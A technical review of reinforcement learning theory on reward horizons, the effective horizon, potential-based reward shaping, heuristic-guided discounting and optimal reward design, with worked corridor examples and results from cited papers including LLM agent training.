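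Laud and DeJong use the definition in an algorithm called HORIZON_LEARN, which takes H as an input and begins with a random policy. When the agent reaches a state whose best action it doesn't yet know, it tries one of the possible H-step policies from there. Once it has tried all of them often enough, it marks the state as known and from then on takes the first action of the most successful policy there. As the early decisions become fixed, the agent reaches later states more often and can learn those. The algorithm stops after enough episodes in a row have passed only through known states.

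The number of episodes this takes grows exponentially with the reward horizon, because the agent has to try every H-step policy. In a deterministic task with four actions, there are four action sequences for H = 1 and 1,024 for H = 5. But the number of episodes grows only slightly faster than linearly with the size of the critical region, and it doesn't depend on the total number of states. In a deterministic task the critical region is just the optimal path, so the agent can ignore nearly all of a very large environment.

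The guarantee requires knowing the reward horizon in advance. The number of episodes also grows in inverse proportion to the chance of reaching the least likely state that the agent needs to learn about. If the agent can reach an important state only by a rare accident, a short reward horizon won't make learning fast.

To see whether an ordinary learning algorithm benefits as well, Laud and DeJong simulated a two-legged walking machine. Each episode lasted about 30 actions, and the goal was to walk as far as possible. The learner used Q-learning, a standard method that stores an estimate of the long-run value of each action in each state. The researchers added an extra reward that they already knew to be helpful, and varied how often the learner received it. In one condition it came after every action. In the others, the learner received the average of the extra rewards after every 5 or every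 15 actions. Over ten runs, the learner took this long to reach an average distance of 11 metres:

| Extra reward | Episodes to reach 11 m |
|---|---|
| After every action | 1,400 |
| After every 5 actions | 2,700 |
| After every 15 actions | 4,500 |
| None | 7,000 |

Longer delays slowed learning, as the theory predicts, but the increase was far from exponential. A delay 15 times as long made learning only about three times slower. That isn't surprising, since Q-learning doesn't try every sequence of actions and its stored estimates carry information back from later rewards. The experiment also changed more than the delay. The learner received an average at the end of each interval, so longer intervals reduced the total extra reward and made it harder to tell which action had earned it.

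In his dissertation, *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Laud (2004) identifies a kind of reward that always has a reward horizon of 1. It rewards the agent for how much each action improves its long-run prospects. This gives a planner of depth 1 all the information it needs, but the designer must know the value of every state to calculate the reward exactly.

### The effective horizon

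The reward horizon is the right measure for a planner that ignores everything beyond its last step. But many learning algorithms get some information about what lies further ahead, even if they never search that far. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) proposes a measure that accounts for this.

They base it on a simple algorithm called Greedy Over Random Policy, or GORP. From its current state, GORP tries every possible sequence of k actions. It runs each sequence m times, acting at random afterwards until the episode ends, and averages the total rewards. It then keeps the first action of the sequence with the highest average and moves on to the next decision. In planning terms, GORP has a depth of k and uses random play as its leaf evaluation.

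If there are A actions and an episode lasts T steps, GORP needs T²A^k m steps of experience, which equals T² A^(k + log_A m). The effective horizon is this exponent, for the best choice of k:

$$H = \min_k \,\big(k + \log_A m_k\big),$$

where m_k is the smallest number of random continuations that gives GORP at least an even chance of finding the optimal policy. The measure therefore combines the depth of the search with the amount of random play needed to evaluate where it ends.

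The corridor shows how random play can replace lookahead. An agent that moves at random from cell 4 collects an average discounted reward of 1.84, compared with 1.01 from cell 2. Going right from cell 3 and then moving at random is therefore worth 1.66, and going left is worth 0.90. With enough random continuations, a depth of 1 suffices in cells 3 to 7, although the reward horizon is 5. However, the continuations count towards the effective horizon. If GORP needed 16 for each action, the effective horizon would be 1 + log₂ 16 = 5, the same as the reward horizon, so random play would have no advantage in so short a corridor.

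The difference can be much larger in long tasks. Laidlaw and colleagues consider a task in which every optimal action earns 1 and every other action earns 0, but the agent receives the sum only at the end. The reward horizon is the full length of the task, since no reward arrives before the last step. The effective horizon stays short, because a good first action raises the average final reward even when all later actions are random. But if only one sequence of actions earns anything, random play almost never finds it, and the effective horizon is about as long as the task.

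To test the measure on tasks that researchers use, Laidlaw and colleagues assembled BRIDGE, a set of 155 deterministic environments. It contains 67 Atari games, 55 levels from the Procgen collection of video games and 33 small grid worlds, with episodes of 10 to 200 steps. The researchers listed every state of each environment, up to tens of millions, to calculate exact values. They then trained two widely used reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and DQN, for five million steps. Both use neural networks and explore largely at random.

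In 104 of the 155 environments, an agent could act optimally by always choosing the action with the highest value under a random policy. PPO found an optimal policy in 80 of these 104, but in only 15 of the other 51. The first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway are typical of the easier cases. The worst-case bound on the experience needed is about 10^25 steps, but the effective horizon is at most 10.2, and both algorithms solved the task in under 1.5 million steps.

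Laidlaw and colleagues also compared the effective horizon with an earlier measure, the effective planning window. Like the reward horizon, the planning window is the number of steps ahead whose rewards an agent must consider, and it ignores everything later. Predictions based on the effective horizon had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the amount of experience PPO needed, compared with 0.69 for the planning window. Half of the predictions based on the effective horizon were within a factor of 31 of the true amount, compared with a factor of about 110,000 for the planning window.

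The evidence is less clear about the effect of changing the rewards. The researchers added potential-based shaping to the grid worlds in 77 ways and predicted how much each would speed up learning. For PPO, the effective horizon's predictions had a correlation of 0.48 with the actual changes, compared with 0.20 for the planning window. For DQN, the planning window did better, with a correlation of 0.70 compared with 0.35 for the effective horizon. Neither measure reliably predicts the benefit of a new reward for both algorithms.

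### Random environments and language models

GORP needs to return to exactly the same state repeatedly, which is rarely possible in an environment with randomness. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) introduces SQIRL, an algorithm that replaces GORP's averages with a neural network trained on randomly generated experience to predict returns. The paper tests SQIRL on versions of the 155 environments in which each action has a 25% chance of being replaced by the previous one.

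Acting greedily on the random policy's values still achieved at least 95% of the best possible return in more than half of these environments. PPO solved 96 of the 155, DQN 76, SQIRL 69 and the original GORP 26. SQIRL never succeeded where both PPO and DQN failed. The researchers tuned SQIRL's search depth and amount of experience separately for each environment. They present SQIRL as a way to explain the standard algorithms, not to replace them. The results suggest that PPO and DQN often succeed because a few steps of lookahead on top of random play are enough.

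It is easier to prove why random play is so informative in special cases. *Random Policy Enables In-Context Reinforcement Learning within Trust Horizons* (2024) shows that in a row of five cells with a reward only at one end, the value of acting at random never increases with distance from the reward, so moving towards higher values leads to the reward.

*Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for a setting that resembles a language model solving a maths problem. The model adds one piece of text at a time, no two sequences lead to the same text, and the only reward is 1 for a correct answer at the end. Under a random policy, the value of a choice is the chance that random continuations will lead to a correct answer. This chance is 0 only if no continuation leads to one. An agent that always takes the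 choice with the highest value therefore reaches a correct answer whenever one is possible, and all correct answers earn the same reward.

The theorem assumes that the values are known. Estimating them by random play would not work in practice, because random text almost never solves a maths problem. He and his colleagues therefore build the value estimates into a language model that is already trained, so their practical method, ROVER, starts with a lot of knowledge about sensible continuations. On three sets of competition problems, ROVER solved 8.2 percentage points more at the first attempt than existing methods did. This result is evidence for ROVER, but it only indirectly supports learning from purely random behaviour.

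The result also depends on all successes being equally good. In cell 1 of the corridor, taking the left exit at once is worth 1, while going right and then moving at random is worth only 0.90. An agent that chooses actions using the random policy's values therefore takes the left exit, although going right all the way to the other end is worth 5.314.

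## How does reward shaping bring distant consequences within the horizon?

The corridor bonuses went wrong when the agent could earn them again and again by moving back and forth. Potential-based shaping prevents this by making the agent pay for lost ground. The designer first gives every state a number Φ(s), its potential, which should be higher for more promising states. The agent then receives an extra reward for each move from a state s to a state s′. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proposed this form for it:

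$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Devidze mentions a textbook example of a robot that is rewarded for collecting rubbish and so has a reason to create more. If the designer instead rewards changes in a potential equal to minus the number of pieces lying around, then without discounting, the robot loses exactly as much reward for dropping a piece as it gains for picking it up.

### The telescoping sum

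Over three steps, the discounted extra rewards are

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)] + \gamma^2[\gamma\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_2)].$$

The first term of each bracket cancels the second term of the next one, which leaves γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). The same cancellation works over any number of steps:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{d-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^d\,\Phi(s_d) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The route between the first state and the last has no effect on the total.

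An optimal agent counts all future rewards, so d has no limit. If the potentials are bounded and the discount factor is below 1, γ^d Φ(s_d) shrinks to zero, and shaping changes the return of every policy by the same amount, −Φ(s₀). The ranking of policies and the optimal policy therefore stay the same, which is the invariance guarantee. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that any other kind of added reward may produce a suboptimal policy unless the designer knows more about the environment. A bonus of 2 for each rightward move was safe in the corridor because its size happened to suit the distances and rewards there.

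A fixed-horizon planner stops after a finite number of steps, d. Shaping still subtracts the same Φ(s₀) from the return of every plan, but it also adds γ^d Φ(s_d), which depends on where the plan ends. A planner that uses Φ as its leaf evaluation adds the same term. A planner that uses shaped rewards and no leaf evaluation therefore makes the same choices as one that uses the designer's rewards and evaluates its leaves with Φ. This is also true in random environments, because the shaping terms add up this way for every possible sequence of states and therefore on average.

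This is why the same extra rewards can guide a short-sighted agent without changing how an optimal one behaves. The fewer steps an agent plans ahead, the more its choices depend on the potential. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent gives the potential at the end of its plan 90% of its full weight when it plans 1 step ahead, 12% at 20 steps and 0.5% at 50.

Shaping helps methods that store estimates of long-run value, such as Q-learning, in a different way, by giving them better initial estimates. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proves that a learner with shaped rewards makes the same updates as one that gets the original rewards but starts with estimates based on the potential.

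### The ideal potential

The best choice of potential is the optimal value function V*. Writing Q* for the optimal action value, the expected shaped reward for taking action a in state s is then

$$R(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'|s,a)\,V^*(s') - V^*(s) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s).$$

This is 0 for an optimal action and negative for any other. Its size is the optimality gap measured over the whole future.

The gap is therefore the same at every depth. Suppose the agent takes action a and then follows an optimal policy. Every later action has an expected shaped reward of 0, so the d-step value of a is the expected shaped reward of a itself, Q*(s, a) − V*(s). An optimal action has a d-step value of 0, so the difference is V*(s) − Q*(s, a), the full optimality gap. The same result holds for a planner that picks its own best continuation, because no expected shaped reward is positive and the best continuation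 therefore earns 0.

Devidze and colleagues state this result for tasks that give rewards only at goals, but the proof also holds without that restriction. The result means that an agent of depth 1 can act optimally by comparing immediate rewards. In an environment with randomness, the shaped reward for an optimal action is 0 only on average, so an agent that learns from experience still has to try each action enough times to estimate its average reward.

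In the corridor, the optimal values give these potentials and shaped rewards:

| Cell | Potential | Shaped reward for left | Shaped reward for right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.314 | −4.314 | 0 |
| 2 | 5.905 | −1.122 | 0 |
| 3 | 6.561 | −1.247 | 0 |
| 4 | 7.290 | −1.385 | 0 |
| 5 | 8.100 | −1.539 | 0 |
| 6 | 9.000 | −1.710 | 0 |
| 7 | 10.000 | −1.900 | 0 |

The potential outside both exits is 0. In cell 3, a step to the left earns 0.9 × 5.905 − 6.561 = −1.247. This equals 5.314 − 6.561, the value of left minus the value of right for an unshaped planner that looks at least seven moves ahead. With shaping, a planner of depth 1 gets this difference from its first reward.

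Leaving on the right now earns 10 − 10 = 0 instead of 10, but the agent still has no reason to postpone it. Stepping back from cell 7 earns −1.9, and returning earns 0.

### When the potential is only a guess

A designer who knows V* and has a model of the environment has already solved the task, so they may not need to train an agent. Training can still be useful when the designer knows the solution but the learner has to acquire it, as when a teacher designs rewards for people. Devidze and colleagues have such cases in mind, including educational games and training simulators.

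The designer also doesn't need the exact values. For a planner of depth 1 in the corridor, the potential only has to be higher in each inner cell's right-hand neighbour than in its left-hand one, above 1.11 in cell 2 so that the agent doesn't take the left exit from cell 1, and below 11.11 in cell 6 so that it leaves from cell 7. Using each cell's number as its potential meets these conditions, and it also works at every greater depth. The designer needs to know little more than that the better exit is on the right. Ng and colleagues give methods for constructing potentials from an agent's distance to the goal or from the subgoals it has reached, which require similarly rough knowledge.

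A poor potential can make a short-sighted agent perform worse than no shaping would. Suppose an overoptimistic designer gives every cell a potential of 100 and leaves the potential outside the exits at 0. An optimal agent isn't affected, because the invariance guarantee applies to agents with unlimited foresight. But a planner in cell 7 compares 10 for leaving now with 100 × 0.9^d for still being inside after d moves. At any depth up to 21, it prefers to stay, and it never leaves. Without shaping, a depth of 7 was enough in every cell.

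Because shaping acts as a leaf evaluation, the earlier bound on the planner's loss applies, with the potential's largest error as ε. A designer who doubts the potential's accuracy can therefore limit the loss by giving the agent a longer lookahead.

Even a perfect potential makes the rewards hard to read. In the original corridor, 2 of the 14 combinations of cell and direction carry a reward, and both rewards are round numbers. With V* as the potential, 7 do, and the numbers mean little without the table. In a task with thousands of states, few people could spot a mistake in such a list. Devidze compares ways of designing rewards and credits potential-based methods with keeping the optimal policy and guiding the learner well, but not with being interpretable. Hand-written subgoal rewards are easy to understand, but they may change which policy is optimal.

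### Where the episode ends

The invariance argument relied on γ^d Φ(s_d) shrinking to zero in a task that never ends. If the task ends after N steps, the term γ^N Φ(s_N) remains. It depends on the agent's final state, so it can change the optimal policy.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. Entering the first earns nothing and entering the second earns 100, but the first has a potential of 1,000 and the second a potential of 10. With a discount factor of γ, the shaped rewards for entering them from a neighbouring state with a potential of 0 are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ. The agent prefers the worthless state whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

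An earlier proposal was to omit the extra reward on the last move. Grześ points out that this only shifts the problem back one step, because the sum then ends with the potential of the next-to-last state. Giving the state where the episode stops a potential of 0 solves the problem. The agent then loses on its last move whatever it gained by moving to states with higher potentials. The same rule applies when a time limit ends the episode, even in a state where the agent could continue in another episode. The state can keep its usual potential in that other episode.

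Giving all final states the same potential is also safe, but only without discounting. With discounting, a potential of 50 outside both corridor exits makes an optimal agent in cell 3 go left instead of right. Leaving on the left earns 0.81 + 0.729 × 50 = 37.3, and leaving on the right earns 6.561 + 0.590 × 50 = 36.1, because the 50 arrives two moves later.

The potential has to be 0 where the task ends, but it has to keep its value where only the planner's lookahead ends. If the designer set it to 0 there too, the shaping would add the same amount, −Φ(s₀), to every plan and so wouldn't change which plan the agent prefers.

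Grześ finds a similar boundary in R-max, a learning algorithm that plans with the model it has built. To encourage exploration, R-max assumes that any action it has tried too rarely leads to an imaginary state of the highest possible value. Its plans stop when they reach an unknown state. The potentials of known states along the way cancel, so even a very accurate potential has no effect on exploration unless it is non-zero at the unknown states. Grześ shows that the potentials of unknown states only have to be non-negative for R-max to keep its theoretical guarantees. Previous researchers had included a term by mistake, which led them to believe that the potential must never be lower than the optimal value. Under the weaker condition, a designer can rank unexplored states by their distance from the goal without checking that their potentials are large enough.

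### Shortening the discount as well

Shaping doesn't shorten an agent's horizon. An algorithm that receives shaped rewards but keeps its old discount factor still tries to work out the distant consequences of its actions, although a good potential has made this unnecessary. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, therefore change the discount factor along with the rewards. They start from a heuristic h, which is a guess at the optimal value of each state, and choose a number λ between 0 and 1. The agent then learns from

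$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) + (1-\lambda)\,\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'|s,a)\,h(s'), \qquad \tilde\gamma = \lambda\gamma.$$

With λ = 1, this is the original problem. With λ = 0, the agent maximises its immediate reward plus the discounted heuristic value of the next state, as a depth-1 planner does when it uses h to evaluate leaves.

Between these extremes, expanding the discounted sum shows that the agent maximises a weighted average of n-step returns, each with h added at the end. Planning depth n has a weight of (1 − λ)λ^(n−1), so λ = 0.5 puts half the weight on depth 1, a quarter on depth 2 and an eighth on depth 3. Adding potential-based shaping with h as the potential and then lowering the discount factor to λγ gives the same objective, apart from the constant −h(s₀).

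An unlimited agent with a discount factor of 0.3 went left from cell 3 of the corridor. Cheng and colleagues' method uses the same discount factor when λ is one third. But with the cell number as the heuristic, going right from cell 3 is worth 3.82 and going left is worth 2.08, so the agent goes right.

The price of the shorter discount is that the invariance guarantee no longer holds. Cheng and colleagues prove that a policy's shortfall in the original task is the sum of two parts. The first, regret, measures how far the policy is from optimal in the reshaped task. The second, bias, comes from having solved the wrong task:

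$$\text{Bias} = V^*(s_0) - \tilde V^*(s_0) + \frac{\gamma(1-\lambda)}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[h(s') - \tilde V^*(s')\big],$$

where Ṽ* is the optimal value in the reshaped task and the average is over the states that the policy reaches. The bias grows if the heuristic overrates the states where the agent spends its time. It is zero if λ = 1, or if h equals V*. Adding the same constant to every value of h has no effect in the never-ending tasks that the theorem covers.

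A lower λ makes the reshaped task easier to solve with limited experience, so the regret tends to fall, but an inaccurate heuristic then does more harm. Cheng and colleagues therefore start with a low λ and raise it during training, so that the agent relies on the heuristic when it has little experience and optimises the true long-term return later. The learning algorithm must also find good actions in every state the agent visits. With λ = 0, an algorithm that optimised only the value of the starting state would learn a good action for that state but not for the states that follow.

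Cheng and colleagues tested heuristics on a chain of ten states. When they halved the discount factor and used no heuristic, the best policy became short-sighted. Using that policy's values as the heuristic didn't correct this at λ = 0.5, but using a random policy's values did, even though the random policy collects less reward from the starting state. The random policy's values rise and fall along the chain much as the optimal ones do, which matters more than how well the policy performs. Random play let agents with little lookahead solve many of Laidlaw and colleagues' games for the same reason.

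Cheng and colleagues also report faster learning with several standard algorithms in simulated robot control and in Procgen games. Their theory explains when to expect such gains, but someone with a new task can't calculate the bias in advance because the formula includes V*, which is unknown.

### Rewarding progress in visual agents

Designers of language-model agents rarely have anything like V*, but they often have a list of subgoals, and the share completed is a natural potential. *ViStep-RL* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to train agents that work through a series of images with tools. In one type of task, the agent reads the text on each image and must later identify the image that contained a certain word. Each image is removed from the model's input when the agent moves on, so the agent has to store what it will need.

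Each task is a graph of subgoals, some of which depend on others. After every action, a program checks which subgoals the agent has achieved with valid evidence. During training, the agent's reward is the change in the share of subgoals achieved, plus some extra credit for retrieving the right stored records, minus a penalty for each error. If the agent loses a subgoal and regains it, the two changes cancel.

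To test this design, Chen, Qin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, in three ways. One version received the change in progress as a reward after each action. Another received the current level of progress instead, so a subgoal achieved early earned a reward again at every later step. The third received no progress reward, only the penalties for errors, including wrong answers. A task counts as complete only if the agent achieves every subgoal and gives the right answer.

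| Progress reward | Complete, 500 tasks | Complete, 200 new tasks | Subgoals achieved, 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change | 25.8% | 15.5% | 51.8% |
| Level | 22.6% | 12.0% | 49.4% |
| None | 23.8% | 12.5% | 54.1% |

Rewarding the level was worse than giving no progress reward. Rewarding change beat rewarding the level by 3.2 percentage points on the 500 tasks (95% interval 1.0 to 5.6), so the advantage is probably real but may be small. The evidence that rewarding change beats giving no progress reward is weaker, because the difference is ten tasks out of 500 and the agents without a progress reward achieved more of the individual subgoals. In a separate comparison on 200 tasks with a 7-billion-parameter model, replacing a reward for the final answer with the progress reward raised completion from 53.5% to 60.0%, a gain of 13 tasks.

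The training method helps to explain why rewarding the level of progress does badly. An action's weight in the update depends on how its reward compares with those of other actions at a similar stage of the task. Later rewards don't count, so the learner has a depth of 1. If the reward is the level of progress, any action after the first success earns something, even if it achieves nothing. Rewarding the change in progress instead gives such an action no reward and no weight in the update. However, a useful preparatory action also gets no credit if it completes no part of a subgoal.

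The progress reward resembles potential-based shaping but differs in two ways. It has no discount factor, which is harmless if the designer doesn't discount either. It also leaves the potential unchanged at the end of the episode, whereas Grześ requires it to be 0. If the potential were set to 0, the last move would cancel the gains of an agent that started with no progress. Chen, Qin and colleagues' agent keeps its gains because the progress reward is the task reward itself, given in parts.

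The invariance guarantee therefore doesn't apply, and partial credit can change what is optimal. Suppose an agent can choose between a plan that always achieves 80% of the subgoals and a plan that is equally likely to achieve all of them or half of them. The second plan averages 75%, so an agent that maximises progress picks the first, even though the first never completes the task and the second does so half the time.

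### Dense and sparse rewards for language-model agents

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested how detailed a reward should be. They used TravelPlanner, a simulated travel agency in which a model searches for flights, hotels and restaurants and then writes an itinerary. An itinerary succeeds if it follows all the commonsense rules, such as not inventing a hotel, and meets all the customer's requirements, such as a budget. The successful example runs used for initial training averaged 9.2 tool calls.

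After this initial training, they trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes with four rewards. The dense reward added up the share of commonsense rules satisfied, the share of requirements satisfied, and bonuses for satisfying all of either kind or everything. The semi-sparse reward kept only the bonuses, and the sparse one paid only for complete success. The staged reward began as the dense one and changed to the sparse one during training. Success rates on 1,000 test tasks were as follows:

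| Reward | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 6.9% | 12.2% | 19.7% |
| Dense | 33.1% | 47.0% | 62.8% |
| Semi-sparse | 30.1% | 48.2% | 58.9% |
| Sparse | 33.8% | 46.6% | 60.9% |
| Staged | 34.9% | 49.9% | 57.0% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that small models need staged guidance and that larger ones do better with a plain dense reward. The evidence for the small models is weak. With 1,000 tasks, each success rate has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points from chance alone, and the staged reward beat the sparse one by only 1.1 points at the smallest size. The evidence is more convincing at 7 billion parameters, where the dense reward beat the staged one by 5.8 points. The sparse reward was never the best, but it was always within 3.3 points of the best. Training with any of the four rewards improved success by far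 more than the differences between them.

The dense reward also lowered performance outside the travel tasks. On seven sets of factual questions that the model could answer by searching Wikipedia, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 41.9% before reinforcement learning, 36.7% after training with the dense reward, and 42.9% after training with the semi-sparse reward. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop with the dense reward to overfitting to the format of the travel tasks.

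None of these rewards shortens the delay between an action and its consequences. Even the dense reward is a single number for the whole attempt, given after the itinerary is finished. The training method compares several attempts at the same task and credits every step of an attempt with the same score, so a good hotel search in a failed plan gets no more credit than a bad one. The dense reward makes it possible to rank failed attempts, which matters when complete successes are rare. The 3-billion-parameter model had a success rate of 25.9% after training only on hard tasks, compared with 49.9% after training on a mixture of easy, medium and hard ones.

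The dense reward isn't based on a potential, so it can favour a plan that is nearly right over a riskier attempt at a complete one. The staged reward removes this incentive by ending with the designer's criterion, much as Cheng and colleagues gradually remove their heuristic. Wu and colleagues suggest that rewards for individual steps could further ease sparse feedback, but they didn't test any.

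## Should the agent's reward be the same as the designer's?

Potential-based shaping changes the agent's rewards but guarantees that an optimal agent will still behave as the designer wants. That guarantee is less useful for a limited agent, because it isn't optimal. The designer can instead treat the reward as a setting, like the planning depth, and choose whichever reward makes this agent behave best.

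### The optimal reward problem

Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, points out that a reward function usually both measures how well the agent behaves and guides its choices. Sorg uses the designer's reward to measure behavior and gives the agent a separate reward to guide its choices.

Suppose the designer is willing to consider a set 𝓡 of reward functions. The agent G(R), which receives the reward R, acts in an environment M and produces a history h of observations and actions. If U(h) is the designer's total reward for that history, the optimal reward problem is to find

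$$R^* = \arg\max_{R\in\mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\,U(h)\;\big|\;h\sim M\langle G(R)\rangle\,\big].$$

The agent's own reward doesn't count towards the score. It matters only through the behaviour it causes.

For example, the designer might add a bonus of 0, 0.2, 2 or 3 to every rightward move inside the corridor. A depth-3 planner that starts in cell 3 then earns 0.81, 0, 6.561 and 0, respectively, under the designer's reward, so 2 is the best of the four bonuses for this planner. A bonus of 0 leaves the designer's reward unchanged, so the best reward in any set that includes this option can't do worse than the designer's own.

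In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues take from evolution the idea that the agent's reward can differ from the designer's. Reproductive success corresponds to the designer's reward. Animals also seek things that don't meet an immediate need. Hungry rats sometimes explore an unfamiliar place instead of eating, and monkeys will press a bar for a chance to look out of a window. Singh and colleagues argue that evolution probably made exploration rewarding in itself because it helped animals to reproduce.

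The best reward can reverse the designer's preferences. Sorg put a Q-learning agent in a small grid world with worms in one corner and fish in another. The agent could eat the worms, or carry one to the fish and use it as bait. The designer's reward was 0.04 for eating a worm and 1 for eating a fish. Sorg varied the agent's lifetime from 1,000 to 50,000 steps and searched for the best reward for each lifetime.

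The agent needed about 12,000 steps to learn to fish. For lifetimes between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the best reward made worms attractive and penalised eating fish, because the agent would have had too little time left to benefit from fishing. From 26,000 steps on, the best reward favoured fish and penalised worms, which discouraged the agent from eating its bait. With the designer's reward plus the best constant, agents didn't gain from fishing until their lifetime reached about 40,000 steps.

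### Limited and unlimited agents

An agent that does badly with the designer's reward may simply have the wrong settings, so Sorg and colleagues distinguish several agents. The conventional agent has the designer's reward and whatever settings the designer prefers. The boundedly optimal agent has the best combination of reward and settings that the available resources allow, and the unbounded agent has the best combination without any limit on resources.

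Their main conjecture is that in many environments the boundedly optimal agent beats even the best-tuned agent with the designer's reward. Testing this directly would mean searching all possible settings, which takes too much computation, so in their experiments they fix the settings and compare the designer's reward with the best reward they can find.

### Foraging with limited lookahead

In their first experiment, a simulated bird looks for worms in a three-by-three grid. Each row is a corridor with a dead end on the right, and the bird can change rows only on the left. There is always one worm, at the end of a corridor. When the bird eats it, another appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The designer's reward is 1 for each worm eaten.

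When the worm is beyond its horizon, the bird wanders at random. Sorg and colleagues gave it a reward with two parts:

$$R(s,a) = \beta_E\,[\text{the bird has just eaten}] + \beta_c\left(1-\frac{1}{c(s,a)}\right),$$

where c(s, a) is the number of steps since the bird last took action a in state s. The second part is 0 if the bird took the action one step ago, 0.5 if it was two steps ago and 0.9 if it was ten. With a positive β_c, the bird prefers actions it hasn't taken recently, so it searches the corridors more systematically until a worm comes within its horizon.

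The researchers chose the two weights separately for each planning depth from 0 to 9, using simulations of 10,000 steps. They then tested each agent for 200,000 steps and averaged the results of 200 trials. The new reward made no difference at depth 0, because an agent that doesn't plan ignores its rewards, or at depths 8 and 9, because the bird could already plan its way to any worm. At the depths in between, the gain was large, and in some cases the new reward helped at least as much as two extra steps of lookahead.

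Sorg and colleagues expect other limits on the agent to show the same pattern, with the largest gain at an intermediate level. This must happen if the gain is zero at both extremes and positive anywhere in between. The size of the gain, which depends on the task, is more informative.

A second experiment removed the limit on lookahead but restricted what the bird could see. The bird knew its location and whether it was hungry, but it could see a worm only when it reached one. It planned as if these observations were the complete state, so its model couldn't record which corridors it had just checked.

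| Agent | Worms per step | Worms in 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.0060 | 1,200 |
| Designer's reward | 0.0000086 | 2 |
| Best reward found | 0.0745 | 14,900 |
| Unbounded | 0.1153 | 23,060 |

With the designer's reward, the bird did far worse than it would have by acting at random. Unlimited planning didn't help, because the model was wrong. The best reward gave recency a weight of 0.989 and eating a weight of only 0.147. It substituted for memory by sending the bird to places it hadn't visited lately. The unbounded agent, which remembers the places it has checked and uses this when it plans, still caught about 50% more worms than the bird with the best reward.

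### Adjusting the reward while the agent acts

To find these rewards, the researchers had to simulate many candidates in advance. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, present a method that improves the reward during the agent's lifetime. They call it policy gradient for reward design, or PGRD. A planner turns rewards into actions, so PGRD can calculate how a small change in each reward would affect the agent's choices. It repeats four steps:

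1. The agent plans to its fixed depth with its current rewards, which gives a value Q(a) for each action a.
2. It chooses an action at random, with probabilities proportional to e^{τQ(a)}. A large τ makes it choose the highest value almost every time. Without this randomness, a small change in a reward would usually have no effect on the choice.
3. For each adjustable number θ in the reward function, it calculates how much a small increase would have raised the log-probability of the chosen action. It adds the result to a running record z, after multiplying the old record by a number β below 1.
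4. It receives the designer's reward r and adds αrz to θ, where α is the learning rate.

Writing μ(b) for the probability of action b, the quantity in step 3 is

$$\frac{\partial \log\mu(a)}{\partial\theta} = \tau\left[\frac{\partial Q(a)}{\partial\theta} - \sum_b \mu(b)\,\frac{\partial Q(b)}{\partial\theta}\right].$$

If θ is the reward for one particular move, ∂Q(a)/∂θ is the expected discounted number of times the agent makes that move in its plan after a. PGRD therefore raises rewards that would have favoured the chosen action over the alternatives, and raises them more when the designer's reward that follows is larger.

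Suppose a depth-3 agent in the corridor returns to cell 3 after every exit. If it happens to go right and leaves with a reward of 10, PGRD raises the agent's rewards along the plans it followed and lowers them along the leftward plans it rejected. Walking to the left exit has the opposite effect. If the record fades slowly, this effect is weaker, because the left exit gives a reward of only 1.

Sorg and colleagues prove that the rewards converge if the agent's model is fixed and some technical conditions hold. The rewards typically converge to a local optimum, where no small change would improve them but a large one might.

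They tested PGRD in a version of the foraging world where 10% of moves go wrong. The planning depths in this report are one higher than theirs, because their depth 0 includes the immediate reward. With a separate reward for every combination of observation and action, agents of all depths came close to the best possible performance. With a reward based on a few recency features instead, agents of depth 4 to 6 reached that level faster, but agents of depth 1 to 3 never reached it.

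In another test, the agent's model wrongly left out the walls between the corridors. Learning took more than ten times as long, and agents that planned further ahead learned more slowly. An agent of depth 1, which doesn't use the model, learned fastest. All the agents eventually performed optimally. This fits a theorem in the paper that if every combination of observation and action has its own reward, any behaviour the designer wants can be produced by some set of rewards, however wrong the model is. Learning rewards this flexible is much like learning the policy directly, and planning speeds it up only if the model is good.

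### What a leaf evaluation can't repair

A designer can also help a short-sighted planner with a leaf evaluation, a score that depends only on where a plan ends. *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2011) compares this with choosing the reward freely. The total effect of potential-based shaping also depends only on where a plan ends, whereas a freely chosen reward can favour one of two routes to the same place.

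Whether this freedom helps depends on the planner's errors:

| Planner | Source of error | Optimal values at the leaves | Freely chosen rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full search to a fixed depth | Short horizon | Remove the error completely | Can do no better |
| Sparse Sampling | Short horizon and small samples | Correct only for the horizon | Can also reduce sampling errors |
| UCT | Short horizon, small samples and poor early moves | Correct only for the horizon | Can reduce all three errors |

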